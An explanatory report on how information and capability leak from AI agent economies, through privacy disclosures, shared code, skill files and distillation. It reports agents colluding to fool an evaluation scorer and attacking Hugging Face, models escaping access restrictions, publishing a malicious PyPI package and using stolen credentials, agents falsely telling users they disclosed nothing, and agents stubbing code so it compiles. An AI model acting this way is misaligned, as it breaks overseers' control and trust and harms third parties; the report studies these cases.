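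The most worrying result concerns the agents' owners. Moltbook publicly links agents to their owners' accounts on X, formerly Twitter, so Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, could match 10,659 agents with their owners. They had a language model read the agents' 44,588 posts from the platform's first week and flag private facts about the owner that did not appear in the agent's public profile. They found that 34.6% of the agents had disclosed at least one such fact. One agent wrote that courts had seized its owner's bank accounts. About three-quarters of the disclosing posts mentioned the owner's occupation, a quarter mentioned location and 2.4% mentioned health.

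Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They rejected 12% of the model's high-confidence flags and found disclosures in 1.7% of the posts it had cleared. The 34.6% figure excludes the less confident flags, more than half of which the checkers upheld, so the true share may be higher. It is harder to tell whether the owners had agreed to the disclosures. Luo and colleagues note that 47.4% of the disclosing posts were negative or mocking about the owner, and few people would ask for such posts. They could not rule out that agents had invented some of the details.

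These agents disclosed the facts without being tricked. They had picked them up through ordinary use, from conversations and perhaps from files on the owner's computer. Agents whose writing more closely resembled their owner's were slightly more likely to disclose something, by 1.32 percentage points for each standard deviation of resemblance. Luo and colleagues suggest that the context an agent accumulates explains both the resemblance and the disclosure. If so, owners can't easily remove the risk without losing some of what makes the agent useful.

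### What agents disclose when they negotiate

In a negotiation, the other side has a reason to ask for an agent's private information, and the agent may lose the deal by withholding it. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 tasks built around this conflict. In each, three to seven agents have up to ten rounds to agree on a proposal, such as a plan to connect renewable power to a grid. Every agent holds private facts that bear on the outcome, and each task is designed to have a solution if everyone knows all of them. In one run, a regional official's agent was hiding a large building project that made a deal urgent, but it told another agent that a "new mega project" was coming.

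After each negotiation, GPT-5 read the transcript and judged whether a reader could infer each private fact. Hints counted as partial leaks. In one condition, the agents had to work out what was sensitive. In the other, their instructions listed the facts to withhold and the penalties for disclosing them.

| Model | Leaked when left to judge | Leaked when told what to withhold | Leaked in full despite instructions |
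|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

Explicit instructions reduced leakage by only 4 to 10 percentage points. Most of the remaining leaks were hints, which a simple filter for forbidden phrases would miss. Companies have since replaced all five models, so the rates are better evidence of how difficult the task is than of how current products perform.

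Agents can leak more when the other side is trying to extract information. *ConVerse* (2025) tested personal assistants that dealt with outside agents in travel, property and insurance. The test included 611 attempts to obtain private data, each hidden in plausible conversation. Across seven models, these attempts succeeded in up to 88% of cases, and stronger models leaked more.

*Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower disclosure rates than *MAGPIE*, from 4,410 pairings of agents in everyday roles, such as a tenant's agent writing to a landlord's. Each agent knew an average of 147 facts about an invented person, labelled by whether they suited the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B disclosed 0.8% of the facts it should have withheld, and Qwen3 4B Instruct disclosed 4.7%. These figures cover only facts stated in full, and most of the facts had little to do with the task,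 which probably explains much of the gap. At a rate of 4.7%, an agent with 100 facts to withhold would still disclose about five.

Qwen also shared 45.6% of the facts that the task required, compared with 24.5% for Llama. None of the seven models shared most of the facts the task required while withholding the facts it did not require. Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but they define capability as how much of the required information a model shares. Larger models often leaked less than smaller ones. Models leaked more in longer conversations, up to three times as much after six turns as after one.

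### What choices and offers reveal

An agent can reveal a fact about its user through the options it chooses, even if it never writes the fact down. *AgentTell* (2026) found such leaks in agents that use web browsers. For example, an agent that registers through a route reserved for one congregation reveals its user's religion. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. Safer options were often available. In 88.1% of sessions with a health provider, the agents typed the details in by hand, which kept the user's other account private.

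Offers can reveal as much as choices. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, imagines an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. It offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking steps show roughly where it will stop. Rani models such an agent with the rule

*oₜ = o₁ + (θ − o₁)(t/T)^α,*

where *oₜ* is the offer in round *t*, *o₁* the opening offer, *θ* the secret budget, *T* the number of rounds and *α* the speed of concession. An observer who knows the rule can solve it for *θ*. If *α* is 1, an agent that opens at $2,600 and has reached $2,800 halfway through must have a budget of $3,000.

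Rani generated 3,000 negotiations this way and trained three kinds of prediction program on the offers. The programs estimated the budget to within 5% of the possible range in 82–83% of cases, compared with about 10% for always guessing the average. Adding random noise to the offers cut that rate to between 32.5% and 40.2%, but also reduced the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97.0% to 90.4%.

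The agent was an easy target for this attack because the rule leads it to offer its whole budget in the last round. Inferring the budget would be harder if the agent stopped short of it. Still, test designers already expect agents to attempt such inferences. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) instructs one buyer to infer the seller's hidden characteristics from price moves and language, and never to reveal its own limit.

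Suppose a seller can provide a service for $2,000, and the most the buyer will pay is either $2,600 or $3,000, with equal odds. A seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit and can name only one price will ask for $2,600 and earn $600, because asking for $3,000 would succeed only half the time and earn $500 on average. A seller who knows the limit can ask for all of it and earn $800 on average, so knowing the limit is worth $200 to the seller.

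The buyer loses as much as the seller gains. Half the time the limit is $3,000, and the buyer then pays $400 more than before, so the average loss is $200. Like the routine, the limit is a non-rival good, but the buyer's advantage depended on being the only one who knew it. The seller's gain is therefore a transfer from the buyer, whereas a carrier that copies a better routine saves fuel that nobody else loses.

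Payment may even encourage disclosure. Tomašev and colleagues imagine two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation on the same date and bargain with a booking agent. One yields and is compensated in the agents' currency. The ledger would record the compensation, but not what the other agents had learned about how badly each user wanted to be near the beach.

### What 1,200 agents wanted to know

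In July 2026, agents at OpenAI exchanged information on a large scale without any market. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of automatically scored cybersecurity challenges. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what had happened. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to figures that the software developer Simon Willison quotes from it, roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

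Early reports, such as Doan and Anderson's *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, said the agents were after the answers to the test. The investigators instead concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days jointly researching how to make the scorer accept it.

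The scorer may have mattered so much because a few lines explaining how to fool it could change the result of every attempt, while the answer to one challenge helps only with that challenge. An agent lost nothing by sharing those lines, and the published accounts mention no payments or swaps. A payment monitor would have missed this sharing, as well as the agents' attempt during the attack to bring in information from an outside company.

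SC Magazine UK reports that the investigators used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits to work out what the agents had said to each other. That is more than $5 for every message and file, though some of the credits went on reading the agents' other records.

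## Software that leaves: code, packages and skill files

The tips that OpenAI's agents shared helped only the agents that read and acted on them. A program does the work itself, so a carrier that receives the delivery pilot's scheduling program can use it even if the pilot's operator has switched off the agent that wrote it.

Once a carrier runs the program on its own computers, the operator also loses the ability to bill the carrier for each schedule or cut it off for not paying. The operator can do both as long as outsiders have to send their orders to a server in the pilot.

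### From a workspace to a stranger's computer

The program starts as a few files in the agent's workspace. If the agent bought computing time to test them, the ledger records the purchase, but the record would look the same if the program had never left.

Suppose the agent then copies the files to a public repository, an online folder whose contents and history anyone can read. To make the program easy to install, the agent also uploads it as a package to a registry such as PyPI, the public collection of software for the programming language Python. GitHub, the best-known repository host, and PyPI both do this for free. An engineer at the carrier then downloads and installs the program by typing one line. The ledger has no entry for any of these steps.

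Often nobody even types that line, because many companies' systems fetch packages automatically when they build other software. A package can also require other packages, which are installed with it. A carrier that installed a mapping tool for another purpose might therefore run the pilot's routine because the tool includes it.

If the operator finds the package and has the registry take it down, new installations stop, but every installed copy keeps working, and the operator has no list of who has one. Download counts are a poor substitute, because one firm's automated systems may download the same package hundreds of times while another firm downloads it once and copies it to fifty offices.

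Software that leaves can still involve payments. An agent may rent a server to host the files, or a firm may build the program into a product and sell it. The operator could see the server payment if the agent paid in credits, but the product sale is between two outsiders and may happen years later.

### A training trick and a malicious package

Two AI companies disclosed in July 2026 that their models had published software without permission. Both cases occurred in tests that didn't involve an agent economy, but the models used the same public sites that an agent in the pilot would use.

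OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work for very long periods. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the small model's weights. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit their work on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past restrictions that should have blocked its access to outside sites. It then opened a pull request, a public proposal to add code to someone else's repository.

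OpenAI soon closed the request, but other entrants had already read it. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Opus read the request and used the discovery in its own entry.

The discovery thus helped a rival's model without any payment. Nobody can measure its value from the citations, because they don't separate its contribution from what each entrant added. The citations do show where the discovery went, which a payment ledger could not have done, but only because the entrants chose to give credit in public. A company that used the trick privately would not appear in them.

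In the second case, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the software that left was harmful. During a test, Anthropic told its model Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test machines online. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the registry's security systems removed it about an hour later.

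One of them belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent some of the company's credentials back to the model, which used them to get further into its systems. The model had not targeted this company and had no information about it beforehand.

Here the outsiders gained nothing, and the only valuable things that moved were the credentials, which went into the agent economy. An operator would have estimated the package's market value at about zero and learned nothing about the danger from that estimate. Removing the package after an hour prevented further installations but could not undo what had already happened on 15 machines.

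To open the accounts it needed, the model looked for a phone number and tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. When these failed, it found a free email provider that did not ask for a number. A payment monitor would therefore have recorded nothing, and if the model had bought a number, the monitor would have recorded only a small phone bill. A person who had to approve every upload would have been more likely to stop either model, but only if the model could not bypass the approval.

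### Know-how in a few pages

A program carries out the procedure its author wrote, whereas a skill file passes on know-how more loosely, as advice to another agent. It is a folder whose only required item is a text document named SKILL.md. The document begins with a name and a one-line description, followed by instructions such as the steps to follow, common mistakes and worked examples. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference material.

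The harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, first shows the agent a short description of each installed skill. If one fits the task, the agent opens the full instructions and runs any scripts it needs. This lets an agent have hundreds of skills installed without reading all their instructions before each job.

The pilot's routine would fit this format well. The description might be "use when assigning parcels to vans", and the instructions would cover how long to wait, when to stop waiting and which parcels can't wait. An agent at another carrier could follow them even if it ran on a different company's model, because a skill is ordinary text and does not change the model's weights.

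Most skills are tiny. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million public skills, compared with 37,000 in a January snapshot, although the two million counts a skill twice if two sites list it. The median SKILL.md file was 4.8 kilobytes, or roughly 800 words, and about 60% of the skills they could download contained only that file. A thousand files of median size would take up less than five megabytes, about as much as one photograph.

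To find out how much skills help, the team assembled 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most would take a specialist at least an hour. Each task came with an automatic test and with skills that contributors had written or chosen for that kind of work, and the team rejected any skill that gave away the answer. The team ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skills and three times without, which made 9,396 runs in all.

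The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 in the OpenHands harness did best with skills, at 67.3%, up from 51.5% without them.

Sometimes a small piece of missing knowledge decided whether agents succeeded. In one task, agents had to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, they improvised statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that named the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the functions for fitting it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. Gains were largest in natural science, at 28.8 points, and much smaller in software engineering, at 11.6, probably because models have learned more about programming from their training data.

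Skills can also make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 solved 18.1% of the tasks without skills and 34.9% with them, slightly more than the stronger GLM 5.1 solved without skills. An outsider with a cheap model could gain more by stealing a skill folder than by paying for a somewhat better model.

Agents gained about 20 points on tasks with short or medium-length skills, but only 0.7 on tasks with the longest. Only five tasks were in that last group, so the figure is uncertain, but it gives no reason to think that useful know-how requires a long document. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills, sometimes because the skill prescribed a more elaborate method than the task needed.

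Li and colleagues also had agents write their own skills. One agent inspected the task and wrote instructions for it without solving it. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those instructions to help.

| Agent | No skills | Skills written by the agent | Skills from contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
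| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents' own skills made results worse by 8 to 12 points, and bad advice was only part of the reason. In ten of twelve runs that Li and colleagues examined closely, the second agent never opened the skills. In others, it relied on a mistake that was stated confidently in a skill. According to one skill, a scanned object's measurements were in millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of a thousand, although the team later changed the test to accept that reading as well.

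The clearest success, in a task about a faulty web application, was also suspicious because the agent's skill listed the exact components at fault and the items the test would check. It worked as an answer key for that one application. For an operator, this means a document labelled as general advice may contain specific details of the environment where an agent wrote it.

These agents wrote their instructions before anyone had solved the task, so the result doesn't settle how useful the strategies agents write from experience are. It does suggest that the skills most worth stealing may at first be those that people give to agents. A carrier that wants its agent to follow company procedure will put the procedure in a skill file, and an agent that can read the file can also copy it into a message.

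The average gain of 16.6 points is probably higher than an ordinary user would see. Li and colleagues chose skills from the best quarter of those available and did not test whether other text of the same length would also have helped. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) proposes a more realistic test, in which agents choose from a library of skills and may carry memories from earlier work, but so far it describes only the design. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) notes that the SkillsBench task set has changed since other teams used it.

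### Writing code once and replacing it everywhere

Open-source software, which anyone may copy and use for free, is probably the largest body of code whose value doesn't show up in payments. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that value. Willison (2025) and Heise's *Harvard study* both give its main result as $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side. The supply-side figure is the cost of writing the most widely used packages once, and the demand-side figure is what it would cost if every firm that uses a package had to write its own.

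To estimate the cost of writing a package, the researchers counted its lines of code and converted them into working hours with a standard model called COCOMO II. They then applied wages from different countries, according to Gaskell, in *The $9 Trillion Value Of Open Source*. For the demand side, they multiplied each package's cost by the estimated number of firms using it. If package *i* costs *cᵢ* to write and *nᵢ* firms use it, then

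*supply side = Σ cᵢ,* and *demand side = Σ cᵢnᵢ.*

Dividing the demand-side value by the supply-side value gives an average of about 2,100 firms per package, with expensive packages counting for more. The whole gap between the two values comes from counting the same code once for each firm that uses it. This is possible because code is non-rival, so one firm's use doesn't prevent another's. The same calculation applies on a smaller scale to the pilot's twenty copies of a routine.

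The $8.8 trillion estimate calls for caution because it assumes that, without free software, each firm would write its own. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that someone would instead write a package once and sell it to the rest. *The Value of Open Source Software* explores this possibility in an appendix, and Whitacre reads the result as only $177 million. He prefers that method because he thinks it is closer to what would actually happen.

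He is right that a free copy saves a firm no more than the cost of its next-best option, and buying is usually cheaper than building. The $8.8 trillion is also more than two and a half times what firms spent on software in 2020, $3.4 trillion by the paper's estimate, so many of them would surely have done without some of those packages. But $177 million can't be the whole answer either, since sellers who earned that much in total would recover less than a twentieth of the $4.15 billion it cost to write the code.

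The $8.8 trillion figure is therefore best read as a ceiling on what firms save through the packages it covers, and that ceiling is uncertain. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, and Gaskell notes that the researchers left out operating systems, whose inclusion would raise the total.

The same article reports that about 3,000 programmers created 96% of the demand-side value. If the value of software from agent economies is equally concentrated, almost all of it will be in a few files, and an operator will learn very little by counting the files that leave.

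### When agents can rewrite the code

AI agents are lowering the cost of writing a package, *cᵢ*, which appears in both sums, and this may be a reason not to worry about leaked code. If the pilot's scheduling program would cost a carrier $30,000 to write, a leaked copy saves the carrier up to $30,000. If an agent could write an equivalent program for $300, the copy would save only $300, and few operators would pay much to guard it.

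A large rewriting project from May 2026 gives the objection some support. Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. The original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments. He estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year to do this. With up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, the port took 11 days, and he spent most of that time monitoring the agents and correcting their instructions.

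Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a version of its model that was not yet public. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version of Bun since June. However, there is some outside support for this claim, as Willison (2026) found a version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any official release.

But the agents were translating a program they had in full, and Sumner deliberately kept the new code close to the old. The project shows how quickly someone who already has a program can produce another version of it, but it is little evidence of how quickly someone could write one without the original. Such fast translation may make a boundary harder to enforce. A carrier with a leaked copy of the scheduling program could have agents translate it into another language within days, and an operator searching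 for copied lines would then find few or none.

The agents also needed a way to check their work. Bun already had a test suite with about a million individual checks, written in a language that let Sumner run it on both the old and new versions. Compiling the code, which turns it into a program that can run, was not a sufficient check. When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which would have let it compile without doing its job. In the first full run of the tests, 972 test files had failures. Two days later, only 23 did, and eventually the tests passed on all six systems that Bun supports.

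Without those tests, the rewrite would have produced a million lines of code that nobody could trust. Much of the value had moved from the code, which was now easy to rewrite, to the tests, which his team had built up over years of finding out what could go wrong. The pilot's scheduling program would have similar tests, perhaps for a blocked street, a driver who falls ill or a parcel of frozen food. A rival's agent could write the program in an hour, but without the tests, the rival might discover a problem with frozen food only after a customer complained.

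Specifications can be just as valuable. In the NanoGPT contest, any capable entrant could have written the new learning-rate schedule, but they didn't know that it worked, and easier programming would not have given them that knowledge. Li and colleagues examined the ten tasks where skills helped most and found that the useful parts included sensible default settings, the right data source and the exact file format required. All of these fit in a document of a few kilobytes.

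The objection is therefore right about ordinary code whose purpose everyone understands. A leaked copy of a standard payroll program, for example, will be worth less each year as agents improve. The objection is much weaker for code that contains a discovery, and it doesn't apply to tests and specifications, which can leak as easily as code because programmers usually keep them in the same repository.

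Data is harder to copy in full than a program because years of delivery records take up far more space, and the records become outdated as streets and customers change. But a program can contain what its author learned from the data. Suppose the pilot's agents needed six months of deliveries to learn that a van should wait seven minutes on a weekday and four on a Saturday. A carrier in a similar city could copy those two numbers into its own program instead of spending six months learning them.

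## Capability copied by training on a model's outputs

A carrier can learn those two waiting times without seeing the pilot's program. It buys a few dozen schedules from the agent and compares when orders arrived with when the vans left. A routine with hundreds of interacting rules would be too complicated to work out this way, but the carrier could still copy it by distillation, which means training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher.

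Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls distillation authorised if it happens within a company or under a licence that permits it. Adversarial distillation often breaks the original model's terms of use. The training can be identical in both cases, so no one can tell from the new model's weights whether it was authorised.

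### From prompts to a trained student

The carrier starts by choosing prompts that cover the situations its vans will face. It might take 10,000 order lists from its own records, including some from snowy days and the week before Christmas. It sends each list to the agent and stores the schedule it returns. At three cents a schedule, this costs $300. It then throws out the obvious failures, such as schedules that put one van in two places at once.

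Next it trains the student to reproduce the schedules. A language model writes one token at a time. (A token in this sense is a word or part of a word and has nothing to do with cryptocurrency.) At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token the teacher actually wrote. Let *xᵢ* be prompt *i*, *yᵢ,ₜ* the token at position *t* in the teacher's output, and *p_θ* the probability assigned by a student with weights *θ*. Training reduces the loss

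*L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁).*

If the teacher wrote "wait seven minutes" and the student gives "seven" a probability of 10% at that point, the token adds about 2.3 to the loss. Once the student gives it 90%, the token adds only about 0.1. The student could memorise the number if it had a single example, but with thousands it usually does better by learning what the lists with long waits have in common, which also lets it schedule orders it has never seen.

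After this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the carrier can refine the student with reinforcement learning. The student attempts new problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For deliveries, the grader could be a simulator that counts kilometres driven. The carrier can pay the teacher to score work that no simulator can judge, such as a reply to an angry customer.

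### What answers, reasoning and grades carry

An answer gives the student only the result. A schedule shows that van 4 leaves at 9:12, but not that the agent considered 9:05 and rejected it because a parcel of frozen food was still on its way. The student has to infer such reasons from many examples.

In the original form of distillation, the student learned more from each answer because it was trained on all the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean removed every handwritten 3 from one student's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. It had learned about them from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits. Commercial services usually return only the chosen text, which contains much less of this information.

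Training on a stronger model's answers alone can make a student model worse. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on such answers, and its score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. They think Qwen's developers had already optimised it for such problems, so its score could fall further than most students' scores.

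A reasoning trace, the steps a model writes before its answer, shows how the teacher reached that answer. The training loss counts every token of the trace, so the student learns to reproduce the rejected options and the checks as well as the conclusion. Companies therefore usually hide the full trace and show customers a summary. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the typical summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini is about a quarter as long as the trace.

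A trace shows the student how a good scheduler works. A grade may be a single number, but because it applies to the student's own attempt, the student learns which of its habits to drop. Frontier Model Forum points out that if the teacher also explains the grade, it reveals its criteria, how it spots errors and how it weighs faults against each other. An operator who searched outgoing messages for copies of the scheduling routine would find only comments on someone else's schedules.

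### What the accusers report

AI companies have accused competitors of distilling their models on a very large scale. Their evidence comes mostly from their own server logs, which outsiders can't inspect, and they have a commercial interest in the matter.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 exchanges, but these included tasks in which Claude graded answers for use in reinforcement learning.

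When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. A distiller with working accounts can train on the outputs of each improved model, whereas someone who steals a program gets only the version that existed at the time of the theft.

The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks* reports that Google made a similar complaint in the same month, about a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. By September, Anthropic's figures were much larger. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese laboratories and gives counts for five of them.

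| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | more than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | more than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | more than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | more than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These numbers include exchanges that gave the laboratories no new training material. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already gathered. Anthropic also says that Alibaba and Zhipu used Claude for ordinary engineering work on their own training systems, which helps a competitor without any distillation.

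Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and used the responses as training data. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests meant for its Kimi models to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as Kimi's and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also received customers' secrets in the requests, including working passwords for systems at several large Chinese companies.

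On 30 September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI described a smaller campaign to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. It later linked more than 15,000 users to similar activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot but could not say whether a single actor was behind all the activity. It also said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded.

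In July, Moonshot denied that its latest model, Kimi K3, was produced by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Anthropic's claims, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The US and Chinese governments have each sided with their own companies. Several AI researchers have disputed the accusations against Moonshot, citing a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

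Researchers, including some from the University of Tübingen and the security company Snyk, looked for evidence of copying in the models themselves. Using 90 questions, they gave open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) the opening words of closed models' reasoning and compared the continuations with the originals. The Indian Express reported that, for certain prompts, Kimi K3's continuations were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and one from the American company Thinking Machines showed no such resemblance to Claude.

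Even so, the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi might have picked up the style from Claude transcripts that others had posted online, or from training data that both companies had bought. The lack of resemblance in DeepSeek's model doesn't rule out distillation, because a student model can learn from a teacher model's answers and grades without adopting its phrasing.

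Some in the industry object to treating distillation as wrongdoing. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote in a blog post quoted by The Indian Express that distillation "is an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works", and warned that restrictions would put the United States at a disadvantage. His argument is strongest for models whose licences allow distillation. Anthropic also accepts distillation with permission, and its complaint is about the use of fake accounts to distil from a service whose terms forbid it.

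### A bill like any other customer's

Many of the accused laboratories seem to have bought their material. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so these laboratories went through resellers who held accounts with Anthropic or with cloud companies. In these cases every step was paid for, and the seller's books would show a customer paying for what it used.

Anthropic says that resellers also opened accounts with stolen credit cards and used API keys taken from legitimate firms. In those cases the ledger still shows a payment, but under the wrong customer's name.

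The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report would have cost $576,000 if each had 2,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. Those lengths are assumptions, because the report gives only the number of exchanges. At that size, the exchanges come to 32 billion tokens in each direction, which cost $96,000 for input at $3 per million tokens and $480,000 for output at $15 per million.

Those were Anthropic's list prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its mid-range model in late 2025. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 and $25. The length of the exchanges affects the cost more than the choice of model does.

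| Input tokens per exchange | Output tokens per exchange | Total at $3 and $15 | Total at $5 and $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | $144,000 | $240,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | $576,000 | $960,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | $1,440,000 | $2,400,000 |
| 2,000 | 20,000 | $4,896,000 | $8,160,000 |

The third row might suit a programming agent that rereads a lot of code before each short reply, and the last row might suit a model that reasons at length. Real bills could be lower, because providers discount repeated input and work that can wait, or higher if the resellers charged a premium. US security agencies say six Chinese companies took billions of tokens through millions of requests, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, but those figures are too vague to determine the length.

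$576,000 spread over 24,000 accounts is $24 each. Even at the peak of Alibaba's alleged campaign, when more than 3,500 accounts made almost 3 million exchanges a day, the same assumptions give about $31 per account per day. A programmer who leaves an agent running all afternoon can spend that much, so a supervisor who looked only for large payments would have found nothing unusual.

The payment records were still useful, even though the amounts were not informative. Anthropic noticed that some of DeepSeek's alleged accounts shared payment methods, which helped show that they belonged together.

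Some buyers of Claude's outputs may never have paid Anthropic. According to Anthropic, data vendors sold SenseTime transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. A transcript is a non-rival good, so a vendor could sell the same one to ten laboratories, and Anthropic would still receive only the original user's payment.

It is tempting to set the $576,000 against the cost of training Claude and treat the difference as the value that leaked. But the money buys only text. The buyer also needs a pretrained student, the chips to train it and engineers to run the training, and Anthropic itself argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips. Claude's training budget, for its part, pays for failed experiments and for abilities that the exchanges never touched. The useful comparison is

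*saving = cost of reaching a given ability without the teacher − cost of reaching it with the teacher.*

The $576,000 is one item in the second cost. Anthropic says that distillers acquire capabilities for "a fraction of the cost" but does not say what fraction. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the legal scholar Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation really contributes before they restrict it.

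### How much of the ability transfers

OpenAI tested one part of that question in an experiment published on 20 November 2026 in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. It trained two copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy received the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The other received what a customer normally sees, which is the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use. OpenAI then tested both copies on cybersecurity benchmarks.

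After supervised fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces generally did better. OpenAI then trained both students further with reinforcement learning, and most of that advantage disappeared. The student trained on the exact traces stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power OpenAI tested, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. With less computing power, the student trained on summaries did better. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* is slightly more favorable to the exact traces, reporting that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets", meaning when the student could do more computing while answering.

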